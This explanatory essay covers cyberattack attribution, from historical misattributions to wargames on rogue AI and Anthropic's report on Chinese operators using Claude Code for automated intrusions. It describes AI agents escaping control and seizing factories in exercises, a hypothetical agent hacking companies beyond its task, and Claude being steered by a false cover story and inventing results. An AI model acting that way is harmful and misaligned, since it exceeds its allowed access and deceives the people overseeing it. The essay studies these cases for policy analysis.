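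Secret intelligence was decisive in attributing Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against the Pentagon, NASA, universities and other American targets that was discovered in 1998. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. Military intelligence then combined the traces on the victims' computers with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which it checked for newly installed communications equipment. With this combined evidence, investigators traced the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

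Combining clues works only if they are independent. Suppose each clue is three times as likely to appear if a country is guilty as if it is innocent. Five independent clues would multiply the odds of its guilt by 243. But one forger could plant the code, the slang and the working hours, and five clues from the same forger are worth about as much as one. An investigator who suspects a false flag should therefore look for evidence the forger could not have controlled, such as an intercepted phone call.

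### Confidence, and why the evidence stays secret

Analysts often attach a confidence level to an attribution. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts the scale that US intelligence agencies use. High confidence generally means a judgment rests on sound reasoning and consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps or assumptions. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but less well corroborated, and low confidence means it is thin or doubtful. These levels describe how well a judgment is supported. They are not percentages, and a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong.

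Confidence can also differ for different parts of the same case. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, a law review article, describes how US agencies came to agree in 2016 about Russia's interference in that year's presidential election. At first they made no formal joint assessment, had minor disagreements, and lacked specific intelligence that Russian officials had told the hackers to pass stolen material to WikiLeaks. When the agencies published an assessment in January 2017, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

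Most official accusations are less explicit. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states only occasionally cited technical evidence and rarely said how confident they were.

Governments have a good reason to keep evidence secret, because it can reveal how they got it. According to press reports that Lin cites, the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures partly on evidence from monitoring tools it had already placed in networks that North Korean hackers might use. Publishing the recordings could have helped North Korea find those tools. Officials sometimes only hint at who was responsible. In October 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described the attack on the Saudi oil company in a speech and then, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace.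 The press took this as an accusation, although he had offered no evidence of a connection.

Companies have commercial reasons as well. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on describing hacking groups, notes that security firms often sell their detailed reports through six-figure subscriptions. Customers who want someone to blame sometimes encourage what the paper calls a "counterproductive obsession with attribution". So a company may feel pressure to name a culprit while keeping the evidence for paying clients.

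Rid and Buchanan, however, argue that publishing more evidence makes an accusation more believable, lets outside experts correct or extend it, and helps other organizations defend themselves. They are probably right in most cases, but publication also warns the intruders. The group behind the Spanish-language program shut down its operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report, which ended any chance of watching it further.

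### Four wrong suspicions

**Solar Sunrise, February 1998.** Intruders broke into at least 11 US Defense Department systems, most of them at air force bases. According to the National Security Archive, officials suspected Iraq because the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Baghdad over weapons inspections, and the systems held logistics data needed to deploy them. Investigators then found that some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. Less than a year earlier, a government exercise had rehearsed a foreign attack on American networks. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called the intrusions "the most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen.

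The intruders were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and their mentor, an Israeli teenager named Ehud Tenenbaum. Investigators took about three weeks to find them and needed records from organizations whose computers the intruders had passed through, including Harvard University. J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in California, reported that the two Californians confessed and said that an Israeli called "The Analyzer" had taught them. Searches of their homes produced information that helped investigators identify him.

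The traffic had passed through the Emirates while the troops were on their way, but the provider there was only a stop along the route, and the timing was a coincidence. In testimony circulated by the mailing list Information Security News, a US official later told Congress that the timing and the Middle Eastern provider had led many officers to suspect "Iraqi information warfare".

**The Illinois water pump, November 2011.** On November 10, a state intelligence center in Illinois reported that someone at a Russian internet address had broken into a rural water district's control system and burned out a pump by switching the system on and off. The report leaked. On November 18, *Water Supply System Apparently Hacked, with Physical Damage* (2011), a blog post on Columbia University's computer science site, treated the event as proof that such attacks were possible and said "that debate is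 now over", though it relied on press accounts.

ICS-CERT, the US Department of Homeland Security's team for industrial control systems, published its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) five days later. Its specialists had visited the site with the FBI, interviewed staff and examined the logs. They found no evidence of an intrusion and concluded that there had been no unauthorized traffic from Russia. They were still investigating why the pump had failed.

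The login really had come from Russia, but it was legitimate. The Associated Press (2011) reported that in June the water district had phoned Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system, and asked him to check some data. He was on vacation in Russia with his family and logged in from there without mentioning where he was. When the pump broke five months later, a repairman noticed the Russian address beside Mimlitz's username, and investigators assumed that a hacker had stolen his password. Mimlitz said that a quick phone call to him would have cleared the matter up.

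According to MuckRock's *The other Russian cyberattack that never happened*, a Senate report later criticized Homeland Security for its role in the Illinois incident, but some years afterward the Washington Post published another false report of Russian hacking, this time in the US power grid.

People still suspect foreign enemies just as quickly. After a series of failures at American water plants in July 2026, a former White House cyber official said it "appears this is a shot across the bow from Iran", according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). Several plants in Minnesota had problems within three days, so coincidence is less likely than it was for a single pump. But the case against Iraq in 1998 was also based partly on a conflict with the suspected country.

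**The attack on Dyn.** On October 21, 2016, a flood of traffic overwhelmed Dyn, a New Hampshire company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. The traffic came from hijacked cameras, video recorders and other household devices, which the attackers controlled with a program called Mirai. The US presidential election was less than three weeks away, and the US government had formally accused Russia of election-related hacking two weeks earlier. Commentators wondered whether Russia or another state was rehearsing an attack on the internet itself.

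The use of Mirai was weak evidence of who attacked Dyn, because its creators had released the code online about three weeks earlier. Within days of the attack, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that early signs suggested a non-state actor. Three American men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, but this did not establish who had used it against Dyn. In December 2020, a person who had been a minor in 2016 pleaded guilty to taking part in the attack. The group had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation network offline. Dyn's other customers also lost service, which made the attack look as if it were aimed at a whole country's internet.

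**Olympic Destroyer, February 2018.** A destructive program disrupted the website and wireless network of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Parts of the program resembled the tools of a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea was an obvious suspect because the event was in South Korea. Some analysts also found code resembling that of Chinese groups.

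Unlike the other three, this attack was the work of a state, but a false flag made it harder to identify which one. In March 2018, Kaspersky's researchers showed that someone had forged one of the links to North Korea. Programs often contain a hidden record of the software that built them. The record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a North Korean tool, but it didn't match the program itself. This discovery discredited the evidence against North Korea but didn't establish who had planted it. In October 2020, the United States indicted six officers of Russian military intelligence for this and other attacks, and the British government blamed the same unit. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes speculation that Russia wanted revenge for losing its place at the Games over a doping scandal.

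Motive therefore helped identify the right country in 2018, when the code was misleading, but an equally plausible motive had made Iraq a suspect in 1998. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a false flag may be meant to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, rather than to fool intelligence services, which can look beyond the technical traces. A forgery that experts expose within a month can still have that effect if it leaves the public thinking that anyone could have carried out the attack.

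### The attributions that held up

These four cases were chosen because the first suspicion was wrong, so they can't show how often that happens. The US government did not formally accuse the wrong state in any of them. It did not publicly blame Iraq in 1998, and the Illinois report named a Russian address but not the Russian government. Formal accusations usually come after months of work, which gives investigators time to discard a bad theory.

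Later evidence has supported many of the formal attributions. Mandiant's findings about Unit 61398 came 15 months before the indictment of its officers. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack in December 2014, many security experts were unconvinced. In September 2018, prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and supported the charge with more than 170 pages on email accounts, servers and shared code, which answered much of the earlier criticism. World Politics Review's *How the U.S. Approach to Cyber Conflict Evolved in 2018* names attribution and indictments as the two areas where Washington had clearly improved that year.

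In July 2020, the European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, on people and organizations in Russia, China and North Korea. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that states increasingly coordinate their public accusations of cyberattacks.

Not all of this support is independent. Allies share intelligence, so five governments that make the same accusation may be relying on one intercepted message. The officers named in an indictment rarely appear in court, so defense lawyers rarely get to challenge the evidence. APT1 suddenly went quiet after Mandiant's report, which suggests that the company had found the right servers but doesn't necessarily mean it was right about who ran them. Even so, detailed charges are more useful than a bare accusation, because outside experts can check the addresses and accounts against their own records. Nobody can count how many formal attributions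 were wrong and never corrected.

### A person with a motive

Much of the evidence depends on people leaving signs of how they live and work. Working hours can reveal a time zone because people sleep. Rid and Buchanan suggest that if a group shuts down slowly after being exposed, a large bureaucracy may have had to approve the shutdown. They also quote Richard Clarke, a former White House official, who thought Stuxnet felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had governed it, because it checked its target carefully to limit other damage. AI agents change the value of such clues because they can work around the clock and write in any language.

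The method also assumes a motive. Rid and Buchanan's strategic question is who was responsible and why, and the suspects they consider are governments, organizations and individual people. They allow for accidental damage, such as when an intruder who doesn't understand a network causes a power outage while only looking around, which investigators might mistake for a warning shot. But that intruder still chose to break in. In Illinois there was no intruder, and investigators wrongly concluded that one had stolen a contractor's password and used it to wreck a pump.

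## 2025: exercises with an AI attack that nobody could attribute

By 2025, some researchers wanted to know how a government would respond to a cyberattack that might have no person behind it. They had no real crisis of that kind to study, so they used tabletop exercises, in which people play officials in an invented emergency and talk through their decisions. The exercise most relevant to attribution is Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran at RAND.

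### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The RAND team ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It is part of a series on crises that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cause. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. Each session took two hours and required no preparation, so the team could repeat the exercise with different kinds of people.

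Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. A facilitator played the national security adviser. The story took place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people in Los Angeles are dead, and there are disruptions across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The government is considering military options against the states it suspects and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents, so it apparently sees both states and AI agents as possible culprits from the start.

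The second turn takes place a week later. Participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Participants review their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now.

### Responses that excluded one another

In every session, participants debated who was behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attack came from a rogue AI agent (RAND's term for one that acts outside anyone's control), the United States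 would have to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these options as mutually exclusive. The sharpest conflict is between the response to China and the other two. A coalition against terrorists and a joint effort to contain an AI agent both need China's help, and a government could probably begin both at once. It could hardly mobilize forces around Taiwan while asking China to cooperate closely on network security. The committee therefore most urgently needed to know whether China was involved, even if it could not yet identify the culprit.

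If the United States had mobilized against China and learned a week later that rogue agents were responsible, the agents would have kept spreading while it responded to the wrong threat. It would then have had to ask for help from a government it had just threatened.

Participants were also reluctant to wait for better evidence, because in all four sessions they worried about further attacks. The less they knew about what might come next, the more they leaned toward aggressive or preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They therefore felt the most pressure to act when they had the least evidence about whom to act against. They also feared that other states would exploit the confusion and wanted ways to deter them.

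Participants asked for analysis that would trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and for analysis that would establish whether the attack was accidental or intentional. The government did not seem to have either. It needs both, because tracing an agent to a Chinese laboratory would not show that anyone in Beijing had ordered it to attack. Many participants noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need help from AI companies. It would also depend on the owners of the damaged networks for information about what the agent had done.

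### Measures that do not depend on attribution

Because they could not settle who was responsible, participants looked for what they called no-regret responses, which would make sense whoever had attacked. They identified these:

- strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military assets, including the systems commanders use to communicate with their forces
- isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised
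- planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

A water plant with better defenses is harder to damage whether the intruder is a Chinese officer, a terrorist or an unsupervised AI agent. Cutting off a compromised data center stops whoever is using it. These measures also give investigators more time.

The label "no regret" is a little optimistic, because participants in every session doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines. They did not know which machines were most at risk, how to take them offline safely, or how doing so would affect the economy. Foreign companies made many of the robots, so the US government would also need their cooperation. In two sessions, participants worried that requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into their products could create security and civil rights problems. Some thought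 the switches would have to be physical, since an intruder could tamper with software.

A defensive step at home can also look threatening from abroad, as might have happened when aircraft took off during the false alarm of November 1979. If the United States suddenly reinforced its military communications during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officers might think it was preparing for war. A government may therefore need to explain some of its responses to the main suspect, even when those responses do not depend on attribution.

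Participants also made proposals that would take longer, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. In one session, they pointed out that agents as widespread as those in the second turn would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so officials would need another secure way to talk. In all four sessions, participants thought a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI would help if the two governments had set it up beforehand. They proposed it for a crisis whose cause they already knew, but it might be even more useful in the first week, when each government could tell the other that its own machines were under attack too.

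### How far to trust the result

The four sessions had 50 participants in all, with 14, 13, 12 and 11 in each. Thirty-three were analysts from RAND and other organizations, and 17 were current or former government officials. Analysts were the majority in the first three sessions, including 11 of the 12 people in the third, while all 11 people in the fourth had government experience. Participants in all four sessions argued over who was responsible, and over China in particular, so the question interested officials as well as analysts.

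The RAND team does not report how many participants blamed China in the first turn, or how many changed their advice after the second. Its findings come from notes taken during the sessions and then reviewed by analysts who had watched the exercise. The team also made small changes to the scenario between sessions. The exercise is good evidence that people's advice depends on attribution, but much weaker evidence that officials presume a state is responsible until someone proves otherwise.

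The design probably made participants more open to the AI explanation than a real committee would be. The researchers deliberately emphasized the risk of losing control of AI, and they sought out people who worked on or were interested in AI policy. Officials who had never thought about AI escaping human control might not list it as a suspect.

In the second turn, participants also learned for certain that AI agents were responsible, which investigators can rarely be sure of. They did not have to work this out themselves or decide whether to believe a report that said so. The exercise shows why a quick and correct answer would be valuable, but not whether anyone could get one within a week.

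### Deciding without a firm attribution

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran games that came closer to testing how people behave when attribution is uncertain. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, described three of them in September 2025. Experts again played a cabinet-level committee after a deadly cyberattack. The evidence against the suspected state was much stronger in some games than in others, though no game included an AI agent among the suspects.

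| Suspected state | Attack and setting | Deaths | Confidence in the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackout during a new offensive in Ukraine | A few, indirectly | Very low |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago during a quarantine of Taiwan | Some, among thousands of people poisoned | Low |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam during regional fighting | Thousands | High |

Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure whether a government was responsible. In the Russia game, one private security company blamed Moscow with high confidence, while another blamed politically motivated hackers. The National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players still wanted to accuse Russia publicly. "We should be willing to jump the gun," one said. Others doubted that allies would support retaliation on such evidence.

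Confidence was also low in the China game, but Harding and colleagues found that events around Taiwan "seemed to tamp down" questions about who was responsible. Players mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago only 11 times. One player objected that the attack might not be Chinese and that it was too early to respond. The quarantine of Taiwan gave China an obvious motive, but it was not evidence of who had entered the water plant's systems.

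When the researchers raised the question of the attacker's intent, most players in all three games agreed that it did not matter. In the China game, the person playing the chief of staff argued that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows that people will die, so the committee could infer intent from the result. This inference is reasonable when a government has chosen the act, but it fails when an AI agent acts without authorization, because the result may be just as foreseeable even though no government foresaw or chose it.

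RAND's participants, by contrast, wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. The scenarios probably explain much of the difference, since the CSIS players were asking what a hostile state had hoped to gain, while RAND's had to ask whether any state had acted at all. A real committee that begins with a state in mind may never ask whether any state was involved.

The CSIS games cannot show how much uncertainty alone slowed the players. The Iran game had the most deaths, the clearest attribution and the weakest opponent, and any of these could explain why its players quickly favored military strikes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and want to run further games that change one factor at a time.

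A later RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, combined uncertain attribution with a possible rogue AI. RAND published the results in March 2026, and *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about them, describes six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As LING MAO fixes these weaknesses, the United States begins to lose its secret access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers serious disruption just before a typhoon.

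In the scenario, the evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove it was responsible. The Chinese state might have attacked, LING MAO might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the situation. Even so, many players argued for aggressive measures. They considered sabotaging LING MAO, stealing it, or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and several spoke of having to "use it or lose it".

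These players may have been acting partly out of fear of a lasting Chinese advantage, which could have made sabotage seem worthwhile whoever was behind the week's attacks. But they took the risk without knowing whether LING MAO had escaped its operators. If it had, an American attack on Chinese networks could have made it harder for the operators to regain control, and would have given Beijing a real attack to answer.

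Cyber Surprise was also one of five scenarios in the 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026 for *Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*. RAND's *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven separate games in which a Chinese campaign exploits anger about AI and job losses. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart, and to reach an attribution in time for it to be useful.

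In the European exercises, attribution was easier but governments still lacked information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

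This was misuse, so officials did not have to ask whether the model had acted on its own. To judge how dangerous the model was, they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They also hesitated to act against a company that their own government had promoted, because that would mean admitting a failure. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the officials lost what leverage they had. The same problems would make an unsanctioned attack harder to attribute, because often only the developer has the provider records, and its government may have reasons not to press for them.

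Exercise designers still often make the attacker a state. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise held on July 21, 2026, with members of two US House committees. The article opens with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, but in the exercise an AI agent played the Chinese government during a crisis over Taiwan, so the players never had to consider whether Beijing was responsible. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a video about another wargame, raises the possibility that during a war abroad, officials may not know at first whether disruptions at home are attacks or coincidences. An exercise that names the attacker from the start leaves this out.

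### How an unsanctioned attack could look like a state's

These exercises and earlier cases suggest how an honest investigation could blame the wrong government. In an invented example, an American company is training an AI agent to predict shipping delays and gives it internet access and a computing budget. The agent discovers that private data would improve its predictions and begins breaking into the companies that hold it. Nobody at the developer has asked for this or knows about it.

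1. **There is no ransom demand.** The agent copies data and asks for nothing, because data is all it needs for its task. Investigators see that the intruder does not want money, so they set criminals aside and start to think about spies.
2. **The targets are valuable to a state.** The agent has entered several ports and a contractor that moves cargo for the US Navy. It chose them because their records improve its predictions. A foreign navy that was planning a blockade would want the same records.
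3. **The servers are abroad.** The agent has rented computing in several countries, and most of the traffic to the ports comes from Hong Kong. Investigators correctly identify the servers but do not yet know who rented them.
4. **The developer does not come forward.** Its engineers see better predictions and no obvious fault. Perhaps one of them notices strange traffic but does not connect it with the ports, or a lawyer advises the company to wait. The investigators have no reason to ask this company for its records.
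5. **A political crisis supplies the motive.** That week, China begins a large military exercise around Taiwan. Officials now have a suspect with a reason to study American ports and a deadline for doing so.

Each technical finding in this case is correct, and nobody has planted a false flag. Investigators go wrong when they treat the findings as independent reasons to suspect China. The timing of the military exercise is a coincidence. The absence of a ransom demand and the choice of ports both follow from the agent's task, so together they are worth little more than one clue.

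An accusation could then make the mistake harder to correct. Beijing would deny responsibility, but officials would expect a denial whether or not China was guilty, so they would learn almost nothing from it. Allies might repeat the accusation on the basis of the same intelligence. And if the developer now discovered the truth, it would have to admit both the break-ins and its part in an international dispute, which would be much more damaging than speaking up a week earlier.

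The case is hypothetical, but several of its parts have happened. Foreign servers and a political motive cast suspicion on Iraq in 1998, and five days passed before OpenAI came forward about Hugging Face. Five days would have been long enough for the committees in these exercises to recommend retaliation during a confrontation with China.

### The "rogue AI" alibi

A government could also order an attack and claim it was an accident. Suppose investigators trace the attack to a laboratory with close ties to that government. Officials there could announce that an experimental agent escaped from a test, and the laboratory could apologize and promise to tighten its controls.

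A false claim that an AI acted on its own would be easier to maintain than many false flags. To frame another country, a forger has to plant evidence that experts may expose, as they did after the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, and the framed country has a strong reason to help them. A government that blames a rogue AI can admit that the servers, the accounts and the model all came from its own territory. It only has to deny that it ordered the attack. Investigators can rarely prove such an order from technical traces, and real AI accidents make the denial more plausible.

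The responses in Robot Insurgency suggest that a guilty government might turn a military threat into an offer of help by persuading Washington that it had suffered an accident.

The alibi also has drawbacks. The government has to admit that a laboratory under its authority lost control of a dangerous system. Victims could then demand compensation, inspections or a halt to the laboratory's work, and refusing would raise suspicion. The excuse would also probably lose credibility quickly, since few people would believe in a second "accident" that hit the same rival during another crisis.

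Other governments can make some of these demands before they know whether the story is true. If an agent on a country's territory is damaging foreign networks, its government should help stop it either way. The chief of staff's argument in the CSIS game has some merit here, because a laboratory that releases a capable agent without adequate limits should expect trouble and can reasonably be asked to pay for the damage. But a careless release is far from enough evidence to justify treating the damage as an act of war.

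### A worked example with invented numbers

Probability can show how much a piece of evidence should change an attribution. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose officials are considering only two explanations for an attack: a state ordered it, or an AI agent carried it out without authorization. At first, they put the odds that a state was responsible at 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

They update the odds by comparing how likely the new evidence would be under each explanation. If it is equally likely under both, the odds should not change. In the shipping case, the lack of a ransom demand might be about as likely from a spy as from an agent seeking only data. It would help rule out criminals but leave the odds between these two explanations at 9 to 1.

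Now suppose investigators find that the intruder ignored military plans and took only data that would improve shipping forecasts. They judge this three times as likely if the action was unsanctioned as if a state sanctioned it. The odds in favor of a state fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so officials should still suspect a state, but with 75 percent confidence instead of 90.

Stronger evidence could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a developer produces records that match the intrusion step by step and contain no order to attack. If such records are thirty times as likely when the action was unsanctioned, the odds that a state was responsible fall to 9 to 30, or a probability of about 23 percent.

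| Evidence | Odds that a state ordered the attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first suspicion | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three times likelier if unsanctioned | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Thirty times likelier if unsanctioned | 3 to 10 | about 23% |

The starting odds matter too. If a crisis over Taiwan had led officials to begin at 99 to 1 in favor of a Chinese attack, the same records would lower that probability only to about 77 percent. That would be reasonable if the crisis had made a Chinese attack that much more likely. If it had only made China easier to think of, officials would be discounting good evidence because of a coincidence.

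The possibility of an alibi also reduces the value of the records. The factor of thirty assumes a 60 percent chance that such records would turn up after an unsanctioned action and a 2 percent chance that a guilty state would manage to fake them. If a guilty state could fake them 20 percent of the time, the records would be only three times as likely after an unsanctioned action as after a sanctioned one, and officials would be back at 75 percent. A second set of logs, held by a hosting company the suspect does not control, would make faking harder and could restore much of the records' value.

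## September to November 2025: the AI-run intrusions that Anthropic attributed to China

Nearly everything the public knows about the AI-run intrusions of September 2025 comes from one set of logs held by Anthropic, which also built the model the attackers used. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days it mapped the activity, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. On November 13 it published its findings and named the group responsible GTG-1002.

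The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat, which interviewed Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, reported four.

### Where people made the decisions

The intruders first built a framework, a program that split each attack into small technical tasks, handed them to several copies of Claude and used the results to set the next tasks. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, people did this work, and Klein considered it the hardest part of the system. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button to start an attack. Most of the programs Claude ran were free ones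 that security testers use every day.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Which organizations to attack, and what cover story to tell Claude |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and picked out the valuable ones | Whether the results justified going further |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Found weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tested it and reported back | Whether to break in |
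| 4. Collecting credentials | Gathered passwords and similar keys and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them to move deeper into the network |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| 6. Writing up | Kept detailed records of the attack | Apparently, when to pass the access to other teams |

Human operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, by Anthropic's count, and made them quickly. In the company's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to 10 minutes. In its example of a database search, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes.

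Klein's description suggests fairly close supervision. He told CyberScoop that Claude would list the systems it found, then wait for a person to review the list before testing them. Anthropic reports no case in which Claude attacked an organization that a person hadn't chosen as a target.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic based its estimate of Claude's share of the tactical work on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than a person could type them. It also read far more data than it wrote. Anthropic inferred that Claude was analyzing the stolen files itself, since an assistant explaining things to a human reader would have written more.

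This is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction, but it does not produce a percentage. Anthropic did not publish its calculation or define a unit of work. Anthropic probably did not simply compare hours, because the operator's share of the time in the two examples above would be about 3 to 5 percent if longer jobs needed longer reviews.

The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. People did that beforehand, and Anthropic's logs would include it only if they had used Claude for it. Klein's other estimate, that the same operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, is easier to interpret.

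In its post about the case, Anthropic first reported a rate of thousands of requests per second. On November 14 it corrected this to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". That is still too fast for a person, but an ordinary script could manage it, so the speed is evidence of automation but only weak evidence that the AI was exercising judgment.

Outside experts disagreed about how much judgment Claude had exercised. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a hybrid and thought existing scripts could have been about as efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought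 the attacks themselves were trivial. He thought the new element was that an AI had largely directed the sequence, and that critics who focused on how trivial the attacks were had missed this.

Anthropic's own account gives some support to Mitrokotsa's doubt, because Claude sometimes invented results and people had to check them. But a script could hardly have read a company's stolen files and sorted them by intelligence value.

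### Why Anthropic blamed China

Anthropic worded the attribution differently in the two documents it published on the case. In the full report, it wrote that "a Chinese state-sponsored group" conducted the operation, without giving a level of confidence. In the shorter post for general readers, it wrote that it assessed this "with high confidence".

That phrase may have been in the post from the beginning. A Bloomberg reporter cited it on November 14, and Anthropic's list of changes made that day includes only an added link and the correction about speed. So Anthropic probably did not become more certain after publication. It seems to have stated its level of confidence in the post for general readers but left it out of the report for specialists.

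Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used a weaker phrase for the case, "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". The phrase appears in passing, and the document also calls other groups "suspected", so Anthropic was not retracting the attribution. But someone who read only this document would think it less certain than Anthropic first made it sound.

Neither of the 2025 documents explains how the company reached its conclusion. As The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out, Anthropic did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or which organizations they had targeted. Klein gave some of the reasons to CyberScoop:

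- The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
- Its targets matched what Klein thought China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, would have wanted.
- The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.
- Anthropic had other evidence that Klein said he could not reveal.

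The strength of the infrastructure evidence depends on the kind of overlap, which Klein did not specify. If GTG-1002 used a server that only one Chinese unit had ever used, that would nearly settle the attribution, but using a popular hosting company would link it to thousands of other customers. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, because many intelligence services and some criminals want access to technology companies, banks and government agencies.

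The working hours fit China, but they also fit Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines, which share its time zone. They are more interesting as evidence of how the operation worked. Claude can run at any hour, so the logs showed office hours only because the framework kept stopping for a person's approval. Those approvals therefore helped to identify the people behind the operation.

The intruders relied on free tools instead of writing their own, so investigators had little of the distinctive code they usually compare with earlier attacks. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams, which suggests an organization with some division of labor, though criminals also sell access to one another.

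The public evidence makes China a reasonable first guess for where the operators worked. The regular hours and the apparent handover make a professional organization more likely than a few hobbyists. But almost nothing Anthropic has published helps show whether a government directed or paid for the work. If the company had strong evidence that one did, it withheld that evidence.

### What provider records can show about an operator

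Provider records are excellent evidence of what an operator asked for. Anthropic could read the instructions to Claude, including the false cover story, and see when people approved the next step. Klein told VentureBeat that each request looked legitimate on its own and that the attack became visible "only in aggregate". Only the provider could put the requests together, and these requests are the best evidence of misuse because they show people directing the attack.

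The records are much less reliable evidence of who the operator is. Anthropic's 2026 report describes people who ran influence campaigns through rotating accounts, foreign phone numbers and services that hid their internet addresses. Other operators used stolen keys, the credentials that let a paying customer's software call the model, so a provider that relied on its billing records would blame the customer for their activity. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

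In the same report, Anthropic also wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In November 2025 it had described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but by September 2026 it had seen lone operators run campaigns that would once have needed a skilled team.

A provider can sometimes identify the people behind an operation without knowing whom they work for. In a later spying case, Anthropic traced the operators to the Chinese city of Changsha and found that two were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for an offensive hacking job. The operators' automated collection matched state intelligence priorities, but they might have been working for an intelligence agency, for a contractor, or to impress a future employer. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news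 sites to a French advertising agency, but it could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles and found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

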